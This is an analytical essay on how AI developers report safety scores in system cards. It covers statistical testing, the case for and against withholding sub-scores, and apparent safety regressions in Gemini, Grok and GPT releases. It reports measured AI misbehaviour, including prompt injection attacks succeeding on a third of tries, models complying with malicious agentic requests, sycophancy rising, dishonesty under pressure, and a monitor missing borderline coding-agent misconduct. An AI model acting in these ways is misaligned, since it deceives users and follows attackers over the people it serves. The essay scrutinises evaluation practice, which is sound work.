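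Readers of a card can't do this calculation from the scores alone, because the scores would be 0.96 and 0.94 in both cases. They need the number of flips in each direction, or at least the standard error of the paired difference, which Miller recommends publishing. For two models, that would add one column to a table.

Pairing helps with non-inferiority tests too. If both models score 0.96 on the same 400 prompts and 12 of their 16 failures are shared, the developer can rule out a fall of more than about 1.2 points, rather than 2.3, and the new model passes with a two-point margin. (This is approximate, since there are only eight flips.)

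Kübler and colleagues developed their method to check whether compressing a model to run faster makes it worse. In one of their examples, compression lowered a Llama model's accuracy by 0.79 points, and the paired test put the probability of a drop this large arising by chance at less than 1 in 50,000. They estimate that treating the scores as independent typically overstates the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2 in such cases. The benefit of pairing is probably smaller for two separate releases, because a model and its compressed copy agree on most prompts, while a newly trained model may fail on different ones.

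They also recommend removing prompts that are unlikely to flip, since these cost money to run and reveal little about which model is better. Removing them makes sense for detecting regressions, but it changes the score, so a developer that does this should not present the result as a general safe response rate.

### Finer slices and false alarms

Developers who are reluctant to read much into a single sub-score have good reason. If a developer divides 400 prompts equally among eight categories, each category has 50 prompts and a standard error almost three times as large as the whole test's. Some categories' scores will fall by chance between releases, so a reader who looks for the worst one will usually find an apparent decline.

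Significance tests reduce this problem but don't remove it. If a developer tests 14 independent categories at the 5% level and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%. With the usual two-sided test, half of the false positives will be apparent improvements, so the chance of at least one false regression is about 30%. The risk is somewhat lower if the categories tend to rise and fall together. OpenAI's August card reports scores for two new models in 21 rows covering disallowed content, under-18 users, images and long conversations. If each of the 42 comparisons were between equally safe models, about two would be significant by chance.

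The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% level by the number of comparisons. With 14 categories, a difference would need a *z* of about 2.91 rather than 1.96. The fall from 0.96 to 0.90 on 400 prompts would still be significant, but detecting a fall from 0.96 to 0.94 would take about 3,340 prompts per model instead of 1,860. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the differences the developer flags, rather than the chance of any false alarm.

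Corrections for multiple comparisons make false alarms rarer but real regressions easier to miss. That is a bad tradeoff in safety testing if the developer then treats "no significant regressions" as good news. I think it is usually better to flag every category that looks worse at the 5% level and retest those with new prompts. If none of the 14 categories had changed, the chance of at least one false regression surviving both rounds would be about 3%, and only the flagged categories would need extra prompts.

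Another option is to pool several results into one test. Kübler and colleagues propose three ways to do this for a set of benchmarks. Pooling can reveal a small decline spread across many categories but not significant in any of them. In the August card, for example, OpenAI describes GPT-5.6 Sol's results on images as "on par" with those of the previous model, but all four scores (hate, extremism, self-harm and erotic content) fell. If each score were equally likely to rise or fall, all four would fall one time in 16. This is weak evidence of a decline, but stronger than any one score might suggest. Developers would still need to publish the separate results, because a pooled test can hide a fall in one category just as an average can.

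### How cards use these terms

In its August results for users under 18, OpenAI reports "gains" on age-restricted goods and activities and on sexual content, then says in the next sentence that it observed no statistically significant differences. The score for age-restricted goods rose from 0.725 to 0.865, but the score for sexual content rose only from 0.962 to 0.971. The largest increase, from 0.635 to 0.808, was for eating disorders, which OpenAI doesn't mention among the gains.

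The eating disorder result probably should have been significant. Two of the older models scored 0.635 and 0.637, and a gap that small implies at least about 330 graded answers. With that many independent answers, an increase of 17 points would have a *z* of about 5. OpenAI may have repeated a much smaller set of prompts many times, or it may have meant that there were no significant *declines*. Readers could tell which if OpenAI had reported the number of prompts and a margin of error.

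In its September card, OpenAI uses "significant" mainly to dismiss bad results. It says Astra's image results "generally improved" and "the regression on hate is not statistically significant". It says GPT-6 Luna's regressions on sexual content involving minors and on self-harm among under-18s aren't statistically significant either. These statements may be correct, but OpenAI doesn't say how large a regression each test could have detected. It also doesn't hold gains to the same standard when it says GPT-6 Luna scored higher in five of the six under-18 categories.

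OpenAI reports the static jailbreak tests in the same card much better, giving a 95% interval for each score that readers can use to compare any two models. On prompts about severe biological risks, for example, GPT-6 Sol resisted 81.3% of attacks (77.0 to 84.9) and GPT-6 Luna resisted 73.0% (68.3 to 77.2). The difference is significant, although many people would assume otherwise because the intervals overlap slightly. Its standard error is about 3 points, so *z* is about 2.7. Two scores whose 95% intervals don't overlap are always significantly different, but scores whose intervals overlap can be too.

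Anthropic usually writes that a difference is "within the margin of error". This is clearly true of the election results, where Claude Haiku 5.5 refused one of the 300 legitimate requests and Haiku 4.5 refused none.

Anthropic also prints margins of error in its longer cards. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 60% in long self-harm conversations, with a margin of up to 14 percentage points. If that is a 95% margin, it suggests a test of about 50 conversations. A test of that size would miss a real fall from 60% to 50% more than four times out of five.

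## What are the reasons for withholding sub-scores, and do they hold?

Developers seldom explain why they leave sub-scores out. Google came closest to doing so in the *Google Transparency Report*, a scored questionnaire about Gemini 2.5 Pro from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM). Google cited security for keeping its training data secret and competition for withholding some computing figures, but gave no reason for not publishing a figure for each type of harm. CRFM gave Google no point for its risk evaluations because most of the six types of harm named in Google's policies had no figure of their own.

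Much of the case for withholding sub-scores therefore comes from researchers or from other fields that publish test results, such as bank regulation. A mathematical result that supports publishing them helps to sort the arguments.

### Why extra detail shouldn't hurt a reader

In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell compared sources of information by how useful they are for making decisions. Suppose one report is a condensed version of another, so that anyone with the fuller report could work out the condensed one. Blackwell's ordering ranks the fuller report at least as high for every decision-maker, whatever that person wants or believed beforehand. A pass/fail status is a condensed version of the sub-scores, so

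E[ maxₐ E( *u*(*a*, *θ*) | *s* ) ] ≥ E[ maxₐ E( *u*(*a*, *θ*) | *f*(*s*) ) ]

where *s* is the set of sub-scores, *f*(*s*) is the status, *a* is what the reader decides to do, *θ* is how the model really behaves, and *u* is how well the decision turns out. The left side is the average outcome for someone who sees the sub-scores, and the right side is the average for someone who sees only the status. The left side can't be smaller, because a reader with the sub-scores can always ignore them.

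Suppose a company is deciding whether to buy a filter for long conversations. The filter costs 1 unit, and going without it costs 6 units if the model is weak in long conversations. One in four models that pass has this weakness. If the company knows only that its model passed, it buys the filter for 1 unit, because going without it would cost 1.5 units on average. If the company also has the sub-score, it buys the filter only if the model is weak, and pays 0.25 units on average.

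The result assumes that there is a single reader who understands the scores and can read them without effort, and that publishing them doesn't change what anyone else does. The serious arguments for withholding sub-scores all depend on one of these assumptions being false. Attackers read system cards too, developers may train for whatever they have to report, journalists may misunderstand the numbers, and companies that expect criticism may stop publishing.

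### Security

An attacker can use a table of sub-scores to find where a model is weak. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 10% of prompts in one sub-test and 4% in another. If each try is independent, an attacker needs 10 tries on average to get an unsafe answer in the weaker area and 25 in the stronger one, so the table saves the attacker at most 15 tries on average.

Published sub-scores give an attacker little help against an ordinary chatbot, since anyone with an account can make 15 tries in a few minutes. They help more where the developer suspends accounts after a few suspicious requests. But customers gain more from the same sub-scores than attackers do, because a customer has to protect every weak area and an attacker needs to find only one. Anthropic's figure of 24.4% for prompt injection in screen tasks gives a business a reason to turn that feature off, while attackers could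 have found the weakness by trying.

Developers already publish weaknesses of this kind. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports how well the company's monitor detects misbehaviour by coding agents that its own staff use. In test runs, the monitor correctly flagged conversations that staff had labelled severe 97.6% of the time, but borderline ones only 69% of the time. Google told Stanford CRFM that Gemini 2.5 Pro's losses on safety tests came mainly from explicit requests for sexually suggestive or hateful content, mostly in creative writing. Google left out the size of the losses but disclosed the type of request behind them, which is the information an attacker could use.

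The security argument is much stronger for tests of dangerous capabilities. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies for *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk. They warn that some details could help malicious users, but they still ask developers to report the number of test items, typical scores, measures of uncertainty and a comparison with human performance. If a detail is too sensitive to publish, they recommend that the developer give it to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and include a statement from that party in its report.

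A test's score can be separated from the material behind it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes a similar distinction between open benchmarks, which are quick and cheap, and closed red-team tests by experts, which are more accurate because they use sensitive details. Most of the danger lies in disclosing the experts' scenarios and the model's answers, and an overall success rate reveals far less than these do.

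Some scores are sensitive, however. If a developer published a separate score for each stage of a weapons project, a malicious reader would learn which stages the model could help with. The developer would have good reason to publish one combined figure and give the breakdown to a government institute, and to delay publishing a serious weakness that it hadn't yet fixed. Neither reason applies to a routine score for hate or self-harm.

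### Gaming

Google told CRFM that it holds back its test prompts "to prevent overfitting", which happens when a model learns the particular questions in a test without learning the general behaviour. If Google posted the prompts online, they could also end up in training data by accident, because developers train models on text from the web. These are good reasons to keep prompts private, but they don't apply to scores, because a score doesn't reveal the test questions.

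A published score can also do harm by drawing a developer's effort towards whatever it measures. But a category result has the same effect, and a developer can raise it with less effort. In the invented self-harm example, a developer that had to publish all three sub-scores couldn't have hidden the loss in long conversations behind the gains elsewhere.

Bank regulators have argued for years about how much of their stress tests to reveal. In these tests, the US Federal Reserve estimates whether a bank would have enough capital to survive a crisis. The Fed publishes the results but only part of the models behind them. Daniel Tarullo, then a Fed governor, said in 2016 that full disclosure of the models would let banks "game the system" by taking risks the models miss.

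Leitner and Williams (2020) analysed this problem mathematically in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*. In their setting, a bank chooses between a safe investment and a risky one. The bank knows what the risky investment would be worth in a crisis, but the regulator has only a rough estimate. If the regulator reveals a passing estimate in advance, the bank makes the risky investment even when it knows the investment is bad. If the regulator keeps the estimate secret, the bank is more careful and sometimes turns down good investments. The regulator can correct for this by making the test easier. With that adjustment, full secrecy is always better than full transparency, although partial disclosure can be better than either. Full transparency can be better than full secrecy if the regulator has to use one pass mark for very different banks.

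Secrecy works in this setting because the regulator has the test and the bank doesn't. An AI developer usually writes the prompts, runs the test, chooses the grader and trains the model. Hiding sub-scores from the public doesn't stop it from training towards its own tests. (This comparison is an inference, since Leitner and Williams did not study AI companies.)

Keeping some tests away from the people who train the model does help. Google says it does this with its prompts, although it passes "high-level findings" back to the model team. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI took half of the prompts in each static jailbreak test from an attacker model that it had not used to create training data. It also revised the card six days after release to clarify which alignment tests it had built after training. A developer could go further and publish separate scores for familiar and unfamiliar attacks. If the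 model did much better on the familiar ones, readers would know that it had partly learned the test, which they can learn only from sub-scores.

### Misreading and noise

The GPT-5.5 card shows that error rates can be far higher on hard prompts than in ordinary use. The model scored 0.822 on difficult harassment prompts, so 17.8% of its answers broke policy. In ordinary traffic, OpenAI estimates that about 0.056% of the model's responses would potentially violate the harassment policy. A journalist who reported the first figure as the everyday failure rate would overstate that rate more than 300-fold.

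OpenAI addressed this by publishing both figures. It describes the everyday estimates as experimental and sometimes significantly biased, but even rough estimates are enough to show that the two rates are very far apart. Averaging the scores wouldn't have prevented the mistake. The nine scores in OpenAI's table of hard prompts average 0.918, and a careless reader could just as easily conclude from that average that GPT-5.5 gives a bad answer 8% of the time. Reporting only "passed" avoids this error but could lead readers to think the model never fails.

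Sub-scores also let a developer explain a strange result. The hate score fell from 0.943 for GPT-5.4 Thinking to 0.868 for GPT-5.5. OpenAI found that the drop came from requests to translate text containing disallowed content. Its policies allow these translations, so it published the low score with a note about the cause. If it had reported only that the two models were "on par", readers would have avoided a false alarm, but they wouldn't have learned that the test was counting permitted answers as failures.

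A developer can handle noise in small slices by reporting margins of error or merging the smallest slices. If it withholds the sub-scores, outsiders can't see when a slice's score drops slightly in three releases in a row, which may be better evidence of a decline than any single drop.

A category result can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a system for organising test results, argues that a single score per benchmark "erases the granularity at which evaluation claims are defensible". For example, a developer may have strong evidence about hate and weak evidence about extremism, and a combined score hides the difference.

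### Lawsuits, rivals and silent competitors

A company's lawyers have reason to prefer "met our threshold" to a table of scores. If someone came to harm in a long conversation about suicide, a published low score for such conversations would help show that the developer knew about the weakness and released the model anyway.

However, a court may order the company to hand over a result it left out of the card. The company would then have to explain both the weakness and why it hadn't told anyone. McCaslin and colleagues mention the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about the painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market. Publishing a weakness also lets customers protect themselves. Fear of lawsuits explains why a developer might withhold sub-scores, but it isn't a reason for the public to accept the decision.

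The commercial argument for withholding sub-scores is harder to dismiss. Developers write their own tests, so a company that uses difficult ones gets lower scores than a rival that uses easy ones. A company that publishes every weak sub-score may also look worse than one that publishes nothing. Disclosure is then penalized if customers and journalists react to the published numbers without asking what other companies left out.

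It isn't clear how often this happens. In its summary of the Astra card, OpenAI volunteered that the model's "monitorability" had decreased, meaning that it had become harder to detect misbehaviour by reading the model's reasoning. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* discussed this decline under a headline about why the model was "so controversial". But eWeek also covered Astra's hacking abilities, which would have drawn attention anyway, and the headline isn't evidence that OpenAI lost customers or would have been better off not mentioning the decline.

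In theory, a developer can look worse by withholding sub-scores than by publishing bad ones. Suppose everyone knows that developers have their sub-scores and could publish them for free. The developer with the best scores publishes, so readers assume that the others are worse. The second-best developer then publishes to avoid being grouped with the rest, and so on until only the worst one is withholding its scores. Economists call this unravelling. It fails if publishing is costly or if readers don't notice that scores are missing, which can easily happen with a long system card.

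Outsiders can draw attention to results that companies don't publish. The Future of Life Institute recorded "None" for DeepSeek's biological and chemical tests, and CRFM gave Google zero for missing figures. Such comparisons shift some of the criticism from companies that publish bad results to companies that publish none.

Silence doesn't always mean bad news, though. Harbaugh and To (2017), in *False Modesty*, show that someone with a good reputation may keep quiet about a modest success, because the people keenest to boast about it are those who have little else to show. They find that full disclosure is the only stable outcome when standards are difficult enough or fine enough, or when people expect little without the news. If this carries over to system cards, a missing "passed" from a respected developer tells us very little, while a missing detailed score is more suspicious. (Harbaugh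 and To did not discuss AI, so this too is an inference.)

### When coarse grades tell the public more

The best theoretical argument for pass/fail reporting comes from voluntary certification, where a company can decline to take part. Independent certifiers such as environmental groups measure products precisely but then publish only a seal of approval. *Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2018) argues that they do this because a mediocre company won't pay to have its mediocrity advertised, but may pay for a seal that it shares with better companies.

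In their simplest example, quality *q* is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each company knows its own quality, and applying for certification costs *c*. The public judges uncertified companies by their average quality. Under exact grading, the company that is just willing to apply has quality *x*, where

*x* − *c* = *x*/2, so *x* = 2*c*

If the cost is 0.4, only companies above 0.8 apply, and the public knows almost nothing about the other 80%. With a pass mark of 0.5, companies that pass average 0.75 in quality and the rest average 0.25. Passing therefore raises a company's perceived quality by 0.5, which is more than the 0.4 cost, so every company above 0.5 applies.

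The table shows the average squared error in the public's estimate of quality (lower is better). "Honours" is a mixed scheme in which the best companies get exact scores and those in the middle get a pass.

| Cost of applying | Exact scores | Pass/fail | Honours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0007 | 0.0208 | 0.0002 |
| 0.4 | 0.0427 | 0.0208 | 0.0107 |

Pass/fail halves the error when applying is expensive, but exact scores are about 30 times as accurate as pass/fail when applying is cheap. Harbaugh and Rasmusen prove that purely exact grading is never the best scheme in their model, but as the cost of applying approaches zero, the best scheme gives exact scores to nearly everyone.

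These results assume that quality is a single number, that an independent certifier measures it perfectly and wants to inform the public, and that taking part is voluntary and costly. System cards differ on most of these points. The developer tests its own model and decides how to grade it, and it has usually run the sub-tests already. Once OpenAI or Google has decided to publish a card, reducing its scores to a pass doesn't bring in another participant. The theory better supports having an independent body offer a simple safety certificate to companies that now publish nothing, though this is an inference from the model that nobody has tested on AI developers.

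Harbaugh and Rasmusen also predict that certifiers will give more detail when they don't depend on a company's cooperation. They found that only five of 174 voluntary environmental labels in OECD countries had exact grades or more than a few levels, while all five mandatory labels were detailed. In the US, the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product met a standard, but the mandatory EnergyGuide label gives the product's energy use.

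Coarse grades may also benefit the public when graders issue them out of self-interest. Biswas, Koufopoulos and Thakor, in *Can Information Imprecision Be Valuable?*, find that credit rating agencies issue coarse ratings to maximise their revenue, but that these ratings can leave society better off than precise ones. So even if a developer withholds sub-scores out of self-interest, we still need to know what the public gains in return before deciding whether withholding does harm.

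### What bank stress tests can and can't teach

Withholding details about individual banks can benefit the public by keeping the financial system stable. *Stress Tests and Information Disclosure* (Goldstein and Leitner, 2018) models a regulator that knows how strong each bank is and wants to limit losses. A bank incurs a loss if its capital falls below a critical level, and it can protect itself by selling a risky asset at a price that reflects what the market knows.

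In an invented example, three banks have assets worth 1.3, 0.7 and 0.4, and a bank is safe if it can sell its assets for at least a critical level of 1. If the regulator publishes everything, only the first bank is safe. If it publishes nothing, the market values each bank at the average, 0.8, and none is safe. But if it gives the first two banks the same high score and the third a low one, the market values each of the first two at 1, and both are safe, one more than under full disclosure.

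How much the regulator should reveal depends on the circumstances. If the average value were already above 1, the regulator could protect all three banks by saying nothing. If banks know their own strength, the strongest may refuse to sell at the average price, so the regulator generally has to reveal more. Goldstein and Leitner also find that full disclosure is sometimes the only best policy when the regulator can't randomise its decisions and must not leave strong banks worse off than weak ones.

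All of this relies on a regulator that commits to a disclosure rule before it sees the results, and on a real benefit from grouping weak banks with strong ones. The second condition seems to fail for most safety sub-scores. A bank that looks stronger than it is can get a better price and become safer as a result. But overstating how well a model handles self-harm doesn't improve the model, and customers may skip precautions they would otherwise take. The closest parallel is a weakness that attackers would exploit if they knew about it, because secrecy prevents some harm until the developer fixes it.

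The costs of disclosure do not necessarily justify secrecy, even for banks. Goldstein and Sapra list several costs of publishing stress-test results, including excessive reactions to public news, but judge disclosure beneficial overall because it promotes financial stability.

### Middle courses

Developers can do more than choose between a full table and a bare pass. The options below deal with different problems.

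| Option | What it helps with | What the public still can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges instead of exact scores | Noise and false precision | Changes within a range |
| A flag on every sub-score that fell | Some security concerns | The score and the size of the fall |
| Delayed release | Weaknesses not yet fixed | Any sub-score until the delay ends |
| Full results for auditors or government institutes | Sensitive weapons and cyber details | Which sub-scores are weak, unless the auditor reports it |
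| A short summary with full scores below it | Misreading | Nothing that the full table contains |

Reporting scores as ranges can hide serious changes when the scores are high. Six of GPT-5.5's nine scores on hard prompts were lower than GPT-5.4 Thinking's, but only three would have moved to a lower range if OpenAI had used the ranges 0.95 to 1, 0.90 to 0.95, and below 0.90. The self-harm score would have stayed in the top range even though it fell from 0.987 to 0.959, which means the share of unsafe answers tripled from 1.3% to 4.1%.

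A flag would have caught the fall in the self-harm score. But it would also have marked the fall in non-violent illicit behaviour, from 1.000 to 0.993, the same way as the much larger fall in extremism, from 1.000 to 0.925. Separate marks for statistically significant and non-significant falls would be better. OpenAI writes that regressions were not significant "for most categories", which implies that at least one was, but it doesn't say which. Marking each row would have made this clear without revealing anything new to an attacker.

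Delaying sub-scores works badly when releases come quickly. Google published its last three Gemini Flash cards about a month apart, so with a three-month delay, customers would have received the sub-scores for 3.6 Flash only after two newer versions had come out. A developer could instead withhold only the sub-score for an unfixed weakness, say that it is doing so, and set a deadline for publishing it.

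Giving full results to auditors suits the most sensitive tests. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* recommends that developers report risks to regulators or internal review boards, red teamers and auditors. An outside check could also reveal discrepancies in the results. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark in their collection had results from only one party. Where several organisations reported the same measure, their results differed by more than 5% in about half of cases. These were public benchmarks of many kinds, so the figures don't show that developers' safety scores are wrong.

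For everyday harms, a layered report prevents misreading without hiding anything. OpenAI published a seven-point safety overview of Astra that links to the full card. Reuel and colleagues propose a more systematic version, in which a reader can start with a family of tests and move down to a single benchmark, a subset of it, and the scoring rule. Their version has separate views for researchers and policymakers, both based on the same results.

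Auditors could add a similar layer for results that must stay confidential. If an auditor writes only that the tests were satisfactory, this replaces one pass/fail status with another for customers. It would be more useful for the auditor to state how many sub-scores they saw, how many had fallen since the baseline model, and whether any had fallen by more than an agreed margin.

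## Can an outsider tell from the card whether a release got worse?

Unless an auditor reports on the full results, outsiders have to judge a new release mainly from its card. How much they can tell depends on what the developer publishes. For three regressions from 2025 and 2026, Google gave only the change in its results, xAI gave scores without a baseline, and OpenAI gave scores for the new model and several older ones.

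### Gemini 2.5 Flash: changes without scores

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025) compares both an April preview and the final release with Gemini 2.0 Flash. The figures are changes in the rate of policy violations, in percentage points, so a plus sign means more violations. Google explains the sign here, but not in the Gemini 3.1 Pro card eight months later. The last column is the difference between the first two.

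| Test | April preview | Final version | Preview to final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text safety | +4.1 | +8.7 | +4.6 |
| Multilingual safety | −0.49 | +1.55 | +2.04 |
| Image-to-text safety | +9.6 | +12.9 | +3.3 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash clearly did worse than its predecessor on Google's automated tests. Google compared the preview and the final version with the same baseline, so readers can also tell that the final version did worse than the preview on all three tests. Google doesn't discuss this second decline, so a company that tested the preview in April and then moved to the final version would have had to calculate it itself.

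Readers could infer that the final version broke policy at least 8.7% of the time on text and 12.9% on images, but they still couldn't learn the actual rate for either model.

An outsider also couldn't tell which harms were involved, because Google gives one text figure for all six of its content policies, which range from child sexual abuse to bad medical advice. Google does say, as it did for Gemini 2.5 Pro, that the losses were concentrated in explicit requests for sexual or hateful material. That is reassuring about the other policies, but the 8.7 points could still include, for example, a small increase in answers that promote suicide.

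Google describes the losses as "overwhelmingly" false positives or not egregious, as it does in its later cards. If one in ten of the extra violations were serious, the model would give 87 more serious answers per 10,000 text prompts than its predecessor. If one in a hundred were serious, it would give about nine more. Both could fit Google's description.

Google attributes the regression to training the model to follow instructions more closely and to engage with prompts that earlier models may have wrongly refused. The model's score for following instructions while staying safe rose by 33.5 points, so users did benefit. But 30.1 of those points were already in the preview. Between the preview and the final version, the score rose by only 3.4 points while text violations rose by 4.6. The two tests have different scales, so we can't say this was a bad trade, but it looks much less favourable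 than it does from the overall figures.

The same card also reports a more reassuring result from evaluators outside the development team. They ran separate tests, with prompts the model team hadn't seen, and found "similar safety performance" to Gemini 2.0 Flash. These tests also covered content policies, including child safety. The model may have gotten worse on one set of prompts and not the other, or Google may count a fairly large difference as similar. Readers can't tell which, because Google gives no figures for the second set.

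### Grok 4.20: scores without a baseline

xAI has used two public tests of AI agents in several cards. In AgentHarm, a user asks the model to carry out malicious tasks such as fraud or harassment, and the score is the share of requests it goes along with. AgentDojo measures how often prompt injection attacks succeed. Lower is better on both.

The scores below come from xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), Grok 4 Fast card, *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) and *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026).

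| Model | Card | AgentHarm | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (API) | August 2025 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Grok 4 Fast, reasoning | September 2025 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Grok 4 Fast, no reasoning | September 2025 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | November 2025 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Grok 4.1 Non-Thinking | November 2025 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Grok 4.20 (single agent) | April 2026 | 0.30 | 0.33 |

The Grok 4.20 card has only the last row. A reader with just that card would know that about a third of prompt injection attacks succeeded, but not that the rate for earlier models was 5% or less.

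We can call this a regression only if the models, settings and metrics match. Grok 4 Fast is a poor baseline because xAI built it for speed and low cost, and it is less capable than Grok 4. Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 Thinking are closer matches for Grok 4.20. Grok 4.20's AgentHarm score is roughly double Grok 4.1 Thinking's, and its AgentDojo score is more than six times as high. xAI doesn't give the number of tasks, but even with 100 tasks per test, chance would rarely produce gaps this large.

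The test settings may differ between releases. xAI tested Grok 4 with its refusal policy in the system prompt (the standing instructions given to a model before a conversation) and found that warning the model about jailbreaks made attacks succeed much less often. It tested Grok 4 Fast with a similar safety prompt and Grok 4.1 with the prompt it used in production. For Grok 4.20, xAI describes how it trained the model to refuse but not which system prompt it used in these tests. If it left the warning out, some of the increase could be due to the test rather than the model.

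The metrics seem to match, although xAI renamed the AgentHarm score from "answer rate" to "violation rate" without saying whether it had changed the grading. The AgentDojo metric has the same name in all four cards.

Another part of the Grok 4.20 card provides a partial check. xAI had an automated auditor test three models in detailed scenarios, and this time the table included older models. When users asked for help with misuse in agentic scenarios, Grok 4.20 complied in 18% of cases, compared with 16% for Grok 4 and 24% for Grok 4.1, which doesn't fit with a doubling on AgentHarm. But when the system prompt encouraged misuse, the rate was 32%, up from 16% for Grok 4 and 20% for Grok 4.1. xAI's explanation is that Grok 4.20 follows system prompts more closely. A model that follows instructions more readily might also do so when they come from an attacker, which could explain the AgentDojo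 result, but this is a guess.

The evidence that Grok 4.20 became more vulnerable to prompt injection is fairly strong, but the evidence that it became more willing to carry out malicious tasks is mixed. xAI could have settled both questions by running Grok 4.1 in the same tests and adding a column for its results.

The text of the card is no help, because xAI seems to have copied much of it from the Grok 4.1 card. Both cards say that safety training was able to "greatly improve the adversarial robustness of our system", even though the success rate for prompt injection had risen from 5% to 33%. Both also say that the model does worse than people on a set of genetic cloning questions. This was true of Grok 4.1, but Grok 4.20 scored 0.67, above the human baseline of 0.60.

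A baseline makes a decline much easier for outsiders to notice. In the Grok 4.1 card, xAI printed Grok 4's results for honesty and sycophancy beside the new ones. The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* reported that both had worsened, with the sycophancy rate rising from 0.07 to 0.19 or 0.23, depending on the mode. That card already gave no baseline for malicious-use tests, so the lack of one in the Grok 4.20 card isn't evidence that xAI was hiding the new scores.

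### GPT-5.6 Sol: scores with a baseline

In its August 2026 card, OpenAI compares GPT-5.6 Sol with the model it replaced in ChatGPT, the June update of GPT-5.5 Instant. Sol had significantly lower safe response rates on gore, disallowed sexual content and long simulated conversations about self-harm.

| Test | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant, original | GPT-5.5 Instant, June | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
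|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gore | 0.812 | 0.604 | 0.827 | 0.765 | 0.865 |
| Sexual content | 0.888 | 0.836 | 0.970 | 0.914 | 0.974 |
| Self-harm, simulated conversations | 0.816 | 0.839 | 0.967 | 0.901 | 0.911 |

The three drops are similar in size, between 0.056 and 0.066, so a card that reported only the changes would make them look about equally serious. If the card also gives the scores, readers can see that the share of unsafe answers rose by about a third for gore (17.3% to 23.5%) but roughly tripled for sexual content (3.0% to 8.6%) and self-harm (3.3% to 9.9%).

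The answer also depends on the baseline. Sol is worse than the June update on all three tests and better than the original GPT-5.5 Instant on all three. Compared with GPT-5.3 Instant, it is worse on gore and better on the other two. OpenAI used the model people were using the day before as its baseline, which is the fairest choice for most purposes, and included the others in the table. If it had compared Sol only with the original GPT-5.5 Instant, it could have reported three improvements.

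OpenAI's summary is less clear than its table. OpenAI writes that GPT-5.6 Luna "also performs comparably with the exception of gore". Because this follows a sentence about Sol's regressions, it sounds as if Luna got worse on gore, but its score went up. For the simulated self-harm conversations, OpenAI mentions only Sol's regression, although Luna's score fell almost as much, from 0.967 to 0.911. The unclear reporting on Luna matters because it seems to be the new default model for people who don't pay for ChatGPT.

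OpenAI gives reasons why the regressions may not affect users. It added a filter to stop graphic erotic content from reaching them, and it further restricts sexual content and gore for users it believes are under 18. It doesn't publish scores with these protections on, so readers can tell that the model got worse on sexual content, but not whether ChatGPT did.

For self-harm, the main reason is the online experiment, in which OpenAI saw no rise in bad responses. Both the experiment and the test could be right, because the test is deliberately hard and the problem may seldom come up in real conversations. Or the experiment may have been too small to detect a rise. Suppose the old model gave a bad answer in 1 of every 10,000 live conversations and Sol tripled that rate. A trial with 10,000 conversations per model would produce, on average, one bad answer from the old model and three from Sol,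 and OpenAI couldn't tell that difference from chance. With 200,000 conversations each, the averages would be 20 and 60, a difference that chance would be unlikely to explain.

An outsider can conclude that the bare model got worse on these tests, but can't tell whether people using ChatGPT got worse answers. OpenAI says it will keep monitoring and investigate why the two methods disagree.

### What makes scores hard to compare over time

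OpenAI's August table covers six everyday ChatGPT models across five releases. To follow a model family over a longer period, or to study a developer that doesn't include a baseline, readers have to combine results from several cards, and many changes between cards can make the comparison misleading.

**Graders and units.** MASK tests whether a model lies under pressure. In April 2026, xAI reported a dishonesty rate of 0.27 for Grok 4.20. xAI's *Model Card* (2026) for Grok 4.6 gives a rate of 0.67% for Grok 4.5. Between the two reports, xAI stopped counting obvious role-playing as lying, so the apparent 40-fold improvement in a few months may be partly due to the new grading. xAI also switched from fractions to percentages, and a reader who missed the percent sign might think the rate had more than doubled.

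Developers sometimes revise an old model's score in a later card. Grok 4 scored 0.60 on a virology test in its own card and in the Grok 4.1 card, but 0.55 in the Grok 4.20 card. Grok 4.20 scored 0.54, which is noticeably lower than the original Grok 4 score but about the same as the revised one. A revision can also change whether a new model's score appears to rise or fall. Grok 4.5 scored 80.4% on CyberGym, a test of hacking ability, in xAI's *Model Card* (2026), but a month later xAI listed its score as 79.0%. Grok 4.6 scored 79.7%, which is lower than the first figure and higher than the second.

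In November 2025, xAI discovered that it had run only the English prompts in the refusal test for its earlier cards, although it had described the test as covering six languages. Grok 4 had scored 0.00 on that test, while Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 0.07 on the full set. If each language has the same number of prompts and Grok 4.1 Thinking refused every English request, it complied with about 8% of the requests in the other five languages. Grok 4 may have done just as badly, but nobody outside xAI can tell. If xAI had published a score for each language, readers would have seen that five were missing.

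Five days after releasing Grok 4.6, xAI corrected its results for self-harm, MASK and two other tests. The changelog lists the tests but not the old scores. In the corrected card, Grok 4.6 wrongly complied with 0.84% of the self-harm prompts, up from 0.50% for Grok 4.5. Readers who didn't save the first version can't tell whether it also showed a regression or reported an improvement.

OpenAI dropped two prompt injection tests from the GPT-6 Astra card and explained that recent models had saturated them. xAI's cards for Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 leave out AgentDojo and AgentHarm. Saturation can't be the reason for dropping AgentDojo, since a third of its attacks on Grok 4.20 had succeeded. xAI added other tests to these cards, including several kinds of jailbreak, but readers can't find out whether the newer models improved on Grok 4.20's poor results.

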